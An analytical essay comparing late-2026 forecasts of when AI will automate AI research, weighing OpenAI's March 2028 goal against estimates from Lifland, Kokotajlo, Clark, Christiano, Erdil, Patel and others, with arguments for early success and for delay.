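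In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) introduced a method based on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of about 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would put it in November 2027. OpenAI's March 2028 goal falls between these dates, so a small disagreement about the doubling time, which nobody measures well, can change whether the forecast meets the goal.

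On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much stronger forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately causes a substantial slowdown in progress. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this an even chance before 2029.

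The change came from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast, a rate their scenario reaches five months later. But METR's estimate covers only one company and well-defined tasks, and it depends heavily on the method of analysis. That seems too little evidence to move a forecast by a year or more.

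| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI that delivers larger research projects under human supervision | Goal: March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers worth more than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
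| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if this century |

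In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) calls his view "reluctant". He co-founded Anthropic, so he sees more than most forecasters but also has a stake in the outcome. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave his estimate in an interview, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano favours pausing work on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

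OpenAI's goal is the least demanding event in the table. A system could deliver larger projects under supervision long before a company would give up its human researchers for it. A leading laboratory should reach OpenAI's goal early if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but OpenAI may still reach it on time even if they are wrong.

For the same reason, the late dates are weak evidence against March 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the date of an event that requires AI to beat strong professionals in every office occupation. AI could automate AI research decades before it beat professionals in the last of those occupations. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses 2040 alongside robots that fold laundry,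 which suggests that his "full automation" covers far more than research.

Erdil disagrees with the early forecasters mainly about what happens after AI can do research. He doubts that better AI systems doing research, with a fixed supply of chips and data, could improve their successors fast enough to fit ten years of progress into about six months. He gives that a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. OpenAI could meet its goal whichever of them is right.

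FutureSearch has forecast an event closer to OpenAI's, but at Google DeepMind. It gives roughly a 31 per cent chance that the company will report crossing one of its alert thresholds for automated or accelerated AI research before the end of 2027. A company can build such a system without reporting it, but the figure is still well below what Lifland and colleagues would imply.

### Reasons to expect success

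The best argument comes from mathematics, and the podcaster Patel (2026) makes it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Within three years, models went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought AI might match the best AI researchers within months.

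Patel thinks AI research suits these abilities even better. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI lab mostly wants to know whether a change improves the model. Much progress has come from persistently combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already worked on attention, its central mechanism, and one AI researcher tells Patel that the transformer could have been invented two years sooner.

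The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply if OpenAI's automated researcher can take its questions from people, but not if the system has to set its own. Mathematics is also an imperfect analogy for AI research, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing whether a promising training method works may take weeks on thousands of chips.

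Patel's essay and the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues are less independent than they look. Both rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. That would be a remarkable change in six months, but the figure depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

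Recent experience favours the optimists as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI the most, which is a reason to give their estimate of 2047 less weight. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

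### Reasons to expect a delay

Todd's rule of thumb is that developments company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's 29-month timeline, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. The later date is unreliable because the rule comes from short forecasts. But the rule puts March 2028 at the early end of the range rather than the middle.

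The intern's current weaknesses are the ones that matter most for longer work. Agents still fail at or need help with most day-long tasks. Patel (2026) still argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. An agent can rely on its notes for three days, but over a month the mistakes it repeats cause serious problems.

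OpenAI will probably announce an automated AI researcher by March 2028, since it will again decide what counts as one. There is a less than even chance that the system will by then complete half of OpenAI researchers' month-long projects without help.

OpenAI might also choose to miss the March 2028 deadline. It restated the date in September and reported "strong progress", but wrote in the same post that the benefits of automated research do not mean that rapid recursive self-improvement "is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It made going ahead conditional on keeping human control and on democratic choices. The summer's pauses lasted weeks, and by December 2026 the company had less than 16 months left. Under Amodei's proposed rule, OpenAI's researchers might be unable to use the last strong model before the deadline for up to three months.

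A miss of that kind would provide little evidence about whether the forecast was technically sound. For outsiders to distinguish delays caused by caution from those caused by technical problems, OpenAI would have to record each pause and its length as it happened. Otherwise, in 2028 it could attribute any delay to caution, and outsiders could not check.
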